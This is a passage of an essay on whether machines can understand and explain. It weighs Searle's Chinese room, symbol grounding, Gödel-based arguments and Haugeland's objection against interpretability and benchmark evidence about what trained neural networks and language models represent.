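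The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses Searle's argument into two premises. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. But a person could run it without understanding Chinese, so running a program is not enough. Searle still believes that machines can think. He regards the brain as one such machine, and he expects that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. In his view a program cannot supply those powers, because it only specifies how to rearrange symbols, and nothing in its rules connects the symbols with the things they stand for, such as hamburgers.

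Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese. They say he is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle replies that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

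This reply assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands. Ordinary computers give some reason to doubt that. When a phone imitates an old games console, the whole console runs inside the phone, but the phone's calendar can't read the console's saved games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by the philosopher David Cole. Suppose people outside the room ask personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The man in the room isn't the author of the answers, and they don't reflect his memories or opinions. If anyone understands Chinese, it is a different person whose beliefs come from the program, just as the alien physicist in the clerk's notebook is a different person from the clerk.

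These critics have found a gap in Searle's argument, but they haven't shown that the room contains any understanding. Searle fairly objects that they assume it does because the answers are good, when the dispute is about whether good answers are evidence of understanding. He adds that by the same standard his stomach would understand something, since it too processes information at some level of description. This objection is less fair, because a stomach can't answer questions. The best evidence would come from how a program arrives at its answers, and by that test a compact program is a better candidate for understanding than Aaronson's giant lookup table.

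The example is also persuasive partly because it is so hard to picture at full scale. To produce one token, a language model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion multiplications and additions. A man who did one every second, without sleeping, would need more than 4,000 years per token. Paul and Patricia Churchland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, imagine someone who waves a magnet, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. Waving a magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but visible light needs about 500 trillion oscillations a second. Intuitions about a man with a rule book may be just as poor a guide to a process on a vastly larger scale.

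Deutsch's argument relies on a computer that simulates a whole brain. Searle imagines a man imitating every neuron of a Chinese speaker's brain by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. He points out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or simulated lactation to produce milk.

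However, some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, and Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that a computer with a program for composing in the style of Bach really writes music. Milk has to contain certain fats and proteins, but an explanation of the seasons is the same whether a brain or a set of water pipes worked it out. Searle is concerned with the explainer rather than the explanation. He thinks understanding depends on the chemistry of the brain, as milk depends on the chemistry of glands, but he doesn't identify the chemical properties that matter. He calls it an empirical question whether Martians made of different stuff could understand anything.

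If Searle is right, the fourth step of Deutsch's argument is false, because explaining involves understanding, and understanding takes more than a program. But the first three steps still hold, and so does most of what Deutsch wants to show. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the native speaker is a physicist, people outside could ask the room for a new theory of gravity, raise objections to it, and get replies as good as hers. The room could produce every explanation she could, and people who read its theories could not tell that nobody inside had understood them.

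### Connecting words to the world

The man in the room can learn how Chinese symbols relate to one another but not what they stand for. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines one meaningless string using others, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad proposes tying some basic words to sensory input. A system would learn, perhaps with a neural network, which features distinguish horses from everything else it sees, and would attach the name "horse" to whatever has them. It could then learn other words from descriptions. For example, if it could already recognize horses and stripes, it could learn the word "zebra" from the sentence "A zebra is a horse with stripes."

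Searle had already rejected a similar proposal, to put the computer in a robot with a camera and movable arms. He replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man could process them by the rules, and his output could move the robot's arms, without his ever finding out that there was a robot. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, accepts the Chinese room argument against programs that only exchange text, but thinks this reply fails. A person can do everything such a program does, because a program is the same whatever runs it. But the robot's camera also turns light into signals, which is not part of the program. The man is therefore no longer doing everything the robot does, so we can't conclude from his lack of understanding that the robot lacks it too.

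Bender and Koller (2020) applied the grounding problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use *e* to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn the pairing, however much text it receives.

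To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies very well, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which has often followed similar messages. Then an angry bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what she means. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

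Their forecast has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, noted that language models already often gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. The octopus had overheard only two people's conversations, whereas a model learns from manuals, physics textbooks and first-hand accounts of bear attacks. The relations among the words in these texts reflect many of the relations among the things they describe. This leaves the octopus argument's philosophical claim, that a text-trained system's words mean nothing except to its readers.

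Some philosophers reply that meaning requires only the relations among words. In Robert Brandom's theory of language, a sentence gets its meaning from its role in inference, including what follows from it and what it rules out. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply this theory to language models, partly because it lets them discuss meaning without deciding whether a model has intentions or consciousness. Brandom also thinks that speakers take on commitments when they assert something, and it is less clear that a model can do this. Arai and Tsugawa combine the theory with the view that truth, for language models, is a matter of consensus. That view suits an explainer badly, because an explanation can be false even when everyone accepts it. If every Greek had agreed that Demeter's grief caused the winter, the first person to deny it would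 still have been right.

Relations among words also leave some things open. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that many networks of representations are equally coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. Suppose a reader who has never seen anything swaps the meanings of "left" and "right". Nearly every sentence about hearts, screws and traffic will still make sense to that reader, whose picture of the world is a mirror image of ours. The reader could explain the seasons, because a mirror image of the Earth's orbit has the same seasons, but would go through the wrong door when told to take the one on the left. Text can therefore convey most of what an explanation of the seasons needs while leaving out something people need to act.

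People fill many such gaps by relying on one another. Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell the difference. Most people's words for quarks and Julius Caesar work the same way. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model's words may also refer to things for this reason, since the text it learned from was written by people in contact with those things. A critic could answer that Putnam intended to use "elm" as the experts do, and that a model has no such intention. That difference may be important, but it doesn't depend on whether the model has ever seen a tree.

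Developers have also trained models on images, and sometimes on the movements of robots. This comes closer to what Harnad asked for, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it solves the underlying problem. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a neural network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "rope" with how rope looks and with the movements people make when they pull it. But it would still work from records of other people's contact with the world, as a text-trained model does, and even a human brain receives only electrical pulses from the eyes.

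Coelho Mollo and Millière favour a kind of theory on which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing which the system uses, and if the system acquired the state for that reason. Certain neurons in the brain respond to edges in a scene, and natural selection kept them because they respond to edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Training on human feedback might give a language model states of this kind. If raters reward true statements about Paris, for example, training will tend to preserve whatever states in the model track the facts about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about the world, not that the model understands anything.

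So the grounding problem affects particular ways of building a machine, not programs in general. A machine that gets no new observations can't test a new theory of the seasons, whatever its words refer to, but engineers can remove that limit by giving it a camera or a colleague who reports what happened.

### Whether understanding has to be felt

Harnad believes that understanding includes both what someone can do, such as answering questions, and what it feels like to understand, say, that the cat is on the mat. He thinks even a perfectly grounded robot might lack that feeling. He credits ChatGPT with an astounding amount of the ability and none of the feeling. Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support the restated version.

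The philosopher David Bourget defended a more precise version in 2017. People sometimes believe a statement without fully grasping it. For example, a person who has never seen colours can believe, on good authority, that ripe tomatoes are red. Bourget thinks it more plausible that grasping a statement consists in having a conscious experience of what it is about than in being able to draw conclusions from it, since this person could learn to draw any number of conclusions about red and still be missing something.

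Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist born without colour vision, came close to being a real example. He knew the physics of colour and how the eye's colour receptors work, so he could explain to people with normal sight why tomatoes look red to them. Yet he wrote in a 1990 account of his condition that none of this knowledge helped him understand the true nature of colours. His case supports Bourget's claim that experience contributes something. It also shows that a person can explain a lot about colour without that experience, since Nordby could have worked out how the tomatoes would look under a different light or to an eye with a receptor missing.

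Others hold that understanding is an ability and needs no particular experience. The feeling of understanding is an unreliable guide to that ability. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices worked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary case of the opposite kind. Someone asked for the sum of 5 and 7 correctly answers "12", but consciously experiences hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If she always answered correctly, her teachers would say that she understood addition, and no test could reveal anything wrong. Harnad concedes that nobody knows why a system that could do everything a person can would need to feel anything.

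For most subjects, then, experience affects how someone understands but not what they can explain. People can explain prime numbers and the curvature of spacetime without having seen either. Explanations of experience itself could be an exception. If people can grasp what red looks like only by seeing it, a machine with no experiences would have the same gap as Nordby, and it might be unable to judge whether a theory of consciousness had left something out. That would be a real but narrow limit on what it could explain, and it would apply only to machines that have no experiences. Neither Bourget's argument nor Harnad's proves that every machine must lack them.

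### Whether anything has to matter

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He meant that the programs he knew of had nothing at stake. But he disagreed with Searle's Chinese room argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it was irrelevant that the man in the room doesn't know Chinese, because the man only implements another mind, which would understand.

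One of Haugeland's examples is a fable by Aesop. A snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake takes revenge on the farmer's animals. The farmer then brings a gift and suggests that they are now even and can be friends again. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his dead son and the snake will never forget its missing tail. To understand the fable, a reader has to see why the farmer's proposal is hopeless, and why it is grotesque to call a son and a tail "even". He doubted that a list of facts about grief could convey this to a reader to whom nothing had ever mattered.

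The objection applies to science as well. A person who doesn't mind being wrong has no reason to give up a theory that contradicts itself. Deutsch thinks inquiry starts with a clash between ideas, but a mind that is content to leave the clash unresolved won't inquire. A universal explainer therefore seems to need something like caring to find problems of its own. It needs much less to understand someone else's explanation, since a bored student can understand the tides.

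Haugeland's requirement would rule out machines only if no program could care about anything. People who care about a question keep returning to it, give up easier tasks for it and are troubled by evidence against their answer. If caring is whatever produces this pattern, a program that simulated a human brain would care. Training a model with rewards may not be enough, because rewards can shape its behaviour without making anything matter to it. Perhaps caring also requires a body to keep alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tom Ziemke's suggestion that a robot with layers of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning. Machines could meet that condition too, so Haugeland's argument is better read as a requirement for designers than as proof that machines can't understand.

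### Whether Gödel's theorem separates people from programs

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that people can see the truth of mathematical statements that no machine can prove. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Suppose that a machine produces statements about whole numbers by following fixed rules. The statements it can ever produce are the theorems of some formal system F, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. Gödel found a way to describe such a system in arithmetic. If "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, the string "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone can recover the string by factorizing 90. Entire proofs turn into numbers as well, so "this statement has a proof in F" becomes a claim about whole numbers. If F contains a modest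 amount of arithmetic, the argument then runs as follows:

1. Gödel's method produces a statement G that is true if, and only if, F doesn't prove G.
2. If F proved G, F could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
3. In that case G is true.
4. A mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The machine can never produce G, so the mathematician is not that machine. The same goes for every other machine.

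If this argument worked, people would have a wider range than programs. It would also refute the first step of Deutsch's argument, because a brain would be a physical object that no computer could fully simulate. Penrose accepts this consequence. He expects a future theory of physics to include a process that computers cannot carry out, and he thinks the brain uses it.

Step 4 is the weak point, as Putnam had already observed in 1960. The mathematician has proved only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she must know that F is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. She may well know that ordinary school arithmetic is consistent. But here F must capture everything she could ever prove, and a full description of it might be as complicated as her brain. She would have to be sure that it could never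 lead to a contradiction, and mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be basic laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to say that those laws led to a contradiction.

Lucas replied that when people discover a contradiction, they withdraw something instead of accepting every statement that follows from it. A program can do that too, but his argument applies only to machines that just list the theorems of a consistent system, and a program that withdraws statements does more than that. Turing had made much the same point in 1947, when he said that the theorems about what machines can't do don't apply to a machine that isn't expected to be infallible. Deutsch would expect an artificial explainer to be such a machine.

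In 1962 C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and anyone else can assert it consistently. Nobody would infer that other people have a mathematical faculty that Lucas lacked. As in Wolpert's proof about inference devices, an outsider can get something right about a reasoner that the reasoner can't, without being any more capable.

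Penrose later tried to avoid the problem with consistency. Suppose a mathematician discovers that her abilities are exactly those of F. She trusts her own methods, so she must trust F and therefore accept G. But F was supposed to include everything she could establish, and it doesn't include G. Penrose concludes that she cannot be F. The argument shows only that she can't know both that she is F and that her methods never go wrong. She might still be F without knowing it. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the problem lies in assuming she knows her own methods are sound, because that assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine.

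Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that it can never solve. He hoped that the first was true. Anyone who believes, as Deutsch does, that brains are computers has to take the second possibility seriously, and it would limit people and machines alike. Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance, as Turing's proof about the halting problem has.

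Lucas never denied that a machine could prove what follows from its axioms, so the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute him. But it shows what mathematicians rely on when they go beyond a formal system. They accept the proof because they trust Lean's axioms, even though Lean cannot prove from those axioms alone that they are consistent. They trust the axioms because they have an idea of what the axioms describe and because years of use have not turned up a contradiction, and a program could weigh the same evidence.

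## What trained models represent and where their understanding fails

Researchers can inspect how a trained neural network produces its replies, which nobody can do with Searle's imaginary Chinese room. Interpretability researchers have found structures in some networks that resemble concepts, records of a changing situation and general rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, match these structures to three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the many ways of describing a thing to one internal representation of it. It understands the state of the world if it also represents how things are related and updates that representation as they change. It has principled understanding, the highest tier, if it replaces memorized cases with a compact rule that covers them all. Beckmann and Queloz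 treat understanding as grasping connections, so they leave aside whether a model feels anything.

### Evidence for a concept

Researchers usually assume, as in the AlphaZero study, that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A language model represents far more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, so the directions overlap slightly and a single neuron contributes to many unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express each pattern of activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list.

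In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", mentions of the bridge in other languages, and pictures of it. A feature for bridges in general could do the same, so the team checked that this one was most active only when the Golden Gate Bridge itself was involved. To show that the model used the feature, they forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

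The last test shows that the feature can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of what the feature normally does, because the network never reaches ten times the maximum by itself. Not every feature has such an influence, and one that activates at the right moments may still do little. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a preliminary report, found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

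### Keeping track of an unseen board

For the second tier, researchers need to find an internal state that matches an outside situation, changes with it and guides the model's answers. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one in a small language model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which were lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The model never received the rules or saw a board. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs, so a square can change owners many times and the last move played there doesn't always show who owns it. The model still proposed legal moves almost every time, even in games with an opening that the team had removed from the training data. Games with that opening made up about a quarter of all possible games.

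To find out whether the model represented the board, Li's team used probes. A simple probe takes the list of numbers **x** that describes the model's activity and calculates **w** · **x** + *b*. The researchers adjust **w** and *b* until the result is positive when some fact holds, such as "there is a black disc on D6", and negative when it doesn't. Simple probes did badly. Probes that were themselves small neural networks recovered the board with error rates as low as 1.7 percent, but a probe that complicated might compute the board even if the model doesn't represent it.

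Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white, and that simple probes could detect this almost perfectly. Both teams also altered the internal board, for instance by switching the owner of a disc, and the model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the model used the representation, although it relied on it less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were good enough by then.

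### From memorized sums to a rule

The clearest example of a network learning a principle, and one of the earliest, is a one-layer network that Nanda and another team trained on clock arithmetic in 2023. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and the count starts again after 12. Their clock had 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The researchers trained the network on some of the 12,769 possible sums and their answers, without giving it the rule, and kept the other sums for testing.

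Beckmann and Queloz explain the method that the team found inside the trained network. It turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a cosine and a sine, and then adds the angles using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five hours is 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first formula gives the cosine of the sum, 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives its sine, (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because going past the top of the circle has the same effect.

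The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and the total. Two o'clock, the right answer, scores 1, but one and three o'clock score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 numbers the nearest wrong answers score more than 0.998. The trained network separates them by doing the same calculation on circles that turn at five different speeds and combining the results. For example, on a second 12-hour clock that turns five times as fast, each hour is 150 degrees, so two o'clock still scores 1 but one and three o'clock score −0.87. The two clocks' scores add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other answer.

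Early in training, the network got every training sum right and most of the others wrong, like a student who had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums jumped to nearly 100 percent, a change researchers call grokking. To find out what had happened, the team took copies of the network from different stages of training and switched off either the rotation method or everything else. They found that the rotation method had been developing gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor, and that accuracy jumped later, as the network discarded the memorized answers.

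Training led the network to discard the memorized answers because the researchers had added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of its parameters. Storing thousands of separate answers takes many large parameters, while the rule needs few, so the rule incurred a smaller penalty. Without a penalty of this kind, the networks did not reliably switch from memorizing answers to using the rule.

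Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it unifies many facts under one principle, compresses them and can deal with new cases. That seems generous, because the network can add any two numbers on a clock with 113 numbers but can't work out how to add on a clock with 114. All its circles are set to 113. A child who understands clocks could work out the new case. The network has learned a rule that covers every case of one task, rather than just memorizing answers, but it doesn't understand why the rule works.

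Large models use similar geometry. An October 2025 study in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's collection of interpretability papers, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. The model uses another method that nobody programmed, in which it represents the number of characters written so far and the width of the line, then rotates one representation relative to the other to detect that the line is nearly full.

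### Orbits without gravity

These successes don't show that a model that learns to predict always learns the underlying principle. Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton explained the ellipse by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn this force law.

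Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote the planets' positions as 20 billion tokens, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, using the true forces at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. A network that was already computing forces should have needed very little extra training to do this, but the forces this network output were badly wrong.

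In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five didn't involve distance. Such a program always returns some formula, so the strange ones mainly show that the predictions followed no simple law.

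The force on a planet depends on its mass, which the network could not have learned from positions because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force readings from each test system in the extra training, which left only the distance to vary. The formula program recovered Newton's law all five times from the simple method they used for comparison, but that method still had an advantage because it received the masses directly.

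Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the network had no indication that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. Even after training, its internal map of space was distorted, and a network that can't measure distances can't calculate a force that depends on them. Liu's team instead gave the network positions as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training, so that it learned to correct small errors before they built up.

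They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, simple probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The same kind of network could therefore come to represent orbits by their shape, as Kepler did, or by forces, as Newton did.

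This shows that such networks can represent forces, but not that they can discover physical laws as physicists do. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, so they supplied an important part of the discovery themselves. The version that resembled Kepler also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a curve to many points evens out the noise. Deutsch's distinction between predicting and explaining applies directly here, since developers who selected networks by predictive accuracy alone would have discarded the one that represented forces.

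Language models have an advantage over these networks because their training text often covers Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, along with ten values of the force, and asked for the missing values. Anyone who guessed that the values were gravitational forces could calculate the rest from just one of them, because the force is inversely proportional to the square of the planet's distance from its sun. Most of the models' answers were poor. The test was small, and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed because they didn't recognize the problem, not because they don't understand gravity. But a large part of how scientists use a familiar principle is recognizing it in unfamiliar data.

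Vafa and colleagues' tests of networks trained on Othello complicate the earlier results. When they had a network reconstruct the board, it often put discs on the wrong squares, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept as much of the board as it needed for its next move. That was still useful for judging which player had more discs. A network first trained on game transcripts learned to do this with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for an identical network without that training.

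### Correct definitions, wrong examples

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete such a poem, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said the word didn't rhyme when asked about it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this kind of failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

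"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with a few questions. A good exam is a set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, and get every exam question right but many other questions wrong. Passing the exam would then be much weaker evidence of understanding for the model than for a student.

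Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still misjudged whether something was an example of it about 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one.

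The models also contradicted themselves. In one case, the researchers asked Claude how two people were related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. Claude answered that they were third cousins, which is right because they share great-great-grandparents. When the researchers showed Claude the answer again and asked whether it was correct, Claude said it was not. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to produce an example of a concept and later to classify it. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning first.

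The study had no human comparison group, and people can also recite a principle and misapply it. Michael McCloskey and colleagues showed in 1980 that many university students, including some who had studied physics, expected a ball shot out of a curved tube to keep curving. Some of the tasks given to the models also required judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, so an answer marked wrong may sometimes have been defensible. But it would be very odd for a person to explain a rhyme scheme perfectly, break it in the next line and see at once that the line didn't rhyme. Such failures in models are the best evidence that a correct definition is a less reliable sign of understanding in them than in a person.

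### Whether newer models still fail

All seven models were out of date by late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests on their successors. Similar experiments suggest that the gap has narrowed but not closed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026) compared models' ability to recognize an acceptable answer with their ability to list all of them. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 for judging answers and 0.67 for listing them. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of only 0.08 on the same problems, though it did worse than GPT-5.1 on numerical ones. Both models had a large gap on programming problems. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably made the gaps larger than users would normally encounter.

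*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests whether a model can find a new rule and apply it consistently. In each task, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to ten new grids. The rules involve simple concepts such as "above and below". Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, got 63 percent of the answers right, while Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the previous generation, got 10.5 percent. If Qwen3.5 had the same 63 percent chance on every grid, it would solve all ten grids in about 1 percent of tasks. It solved all ten in 23 percent, so it seems to have found the rule in some tasks. In another 70 percent, it solved some grids and failed others, which suggests that it often found something close to the rule.

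Stronger models are more consistent but still have lapses. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, Google's Gemini 4 Neon answered 96.8 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt but scored 85.8 percent on a stricter measure of consistency across families of related questions.

*TempoBench* (2025) tests the difference between predicting and explaining more directly. It asks models to simulate a system step by step and to identify which inputs were needed to produce a given result. Every leading model tested got at least 75 percent of the simulation steps right, and the best got 96 percent. But at most 66 percent of the inputs any model named as causes were needed. Models that answered immediately tended to list nearly every input, so they found about 94 percent of the true causes but also included many irrelevant inputs. Models that reasoned at length listed fewer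 irrelevant inputs but missed about half the true causes. Someone who can predict what a machine will do next, but can't identify which of its parts are responsible, can't yet explain how it works.

### Many mechanisms at once

A model can succeed and fail on the same concept partly because it usually has more than one way of doing something. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku runs several calculations in parallel. One estimates the total at about 92. Another finds only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give the correct answer, 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The model recalls facts in a similar way. When it completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

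Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. Bad mechanisms can override good ones. In some models, researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument. These models still accept "all apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" more readily than an equally valid argument with absurd premises. Other circuits respond to how plausible the sentences sound, and can outweigh the circuit that follows the logic.

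Jack Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by measuring how much a model's average error rose when they slightly changed different parts of its parameters. Changing parts that the model uses for many kinds of text raised the error sharply, while changing parts that serve a few special cases made little difference. When the team removed the special-purpose parts, the model largely lost the ability to recite passages word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. So the mix includes general mechanisms, but we can't tell from a correct answer alone whether they produced it.

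Human understanding may not be much more unified than a model's at any given moment. In experiments that Jonathan Evans and colleagues published in 1983, people accepted 71 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56 percent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Beckmann and Queloz agree that people rely on shortcuts, but think people differ from models in their ability to override a shortcut and their desire to explain more with fewer principles. A student who watches the ball leave the curved tube in a straight line can correct a wrong idea about motion and apply the corrected idea to planets.

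A language model's parameters normally stay the same after training, so it can't improve its understanding permanently in this way. Within one conversation the contrast is weaker, because a model that writes out its reasoning can notice that its first answer conflicts with a principle and correct it. The evidence for a motley mix comes mostly from how models produce single tokens, and is less informative about what they can do over thousands of them. People don't achieve much unity alone either. Scientists took centuries to explain falling apples and planets with one law, and did it by writing to each other and finding each other's mistakes.

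### More than one kind of understanding

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute suggested in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023) that the question of whether models understand may have no single answer. In their account, human understanding rests on concepts and on mental models of cause and effect, which let people cope with new situations after seeing very few examples. Language models draw on statistical patterns in more text than anyone could read. Mitchell and Krakauer proposed that researchers study these as different kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems. Models would do better at tasks that need enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people at tasks with little data but a strong causal mechanism to find.

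The proposal fits the orbit experiments well, since the network had vast amounts of data and found no mechanism. It fits recent mathematics less well, because when Alpöge and Claude found their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, there was no accepted proof for the model to imitate. The idea of different kinds of understanding can also become too easy to vary. If every success counts as some kind of understanding and every failure as a sign of an unfamiliar kind, no result could count against the idea. To avoid this, a researcher has to say in advance what each kind enables a system to do, as Mitchell and Krakauer began to do with their division of problems.

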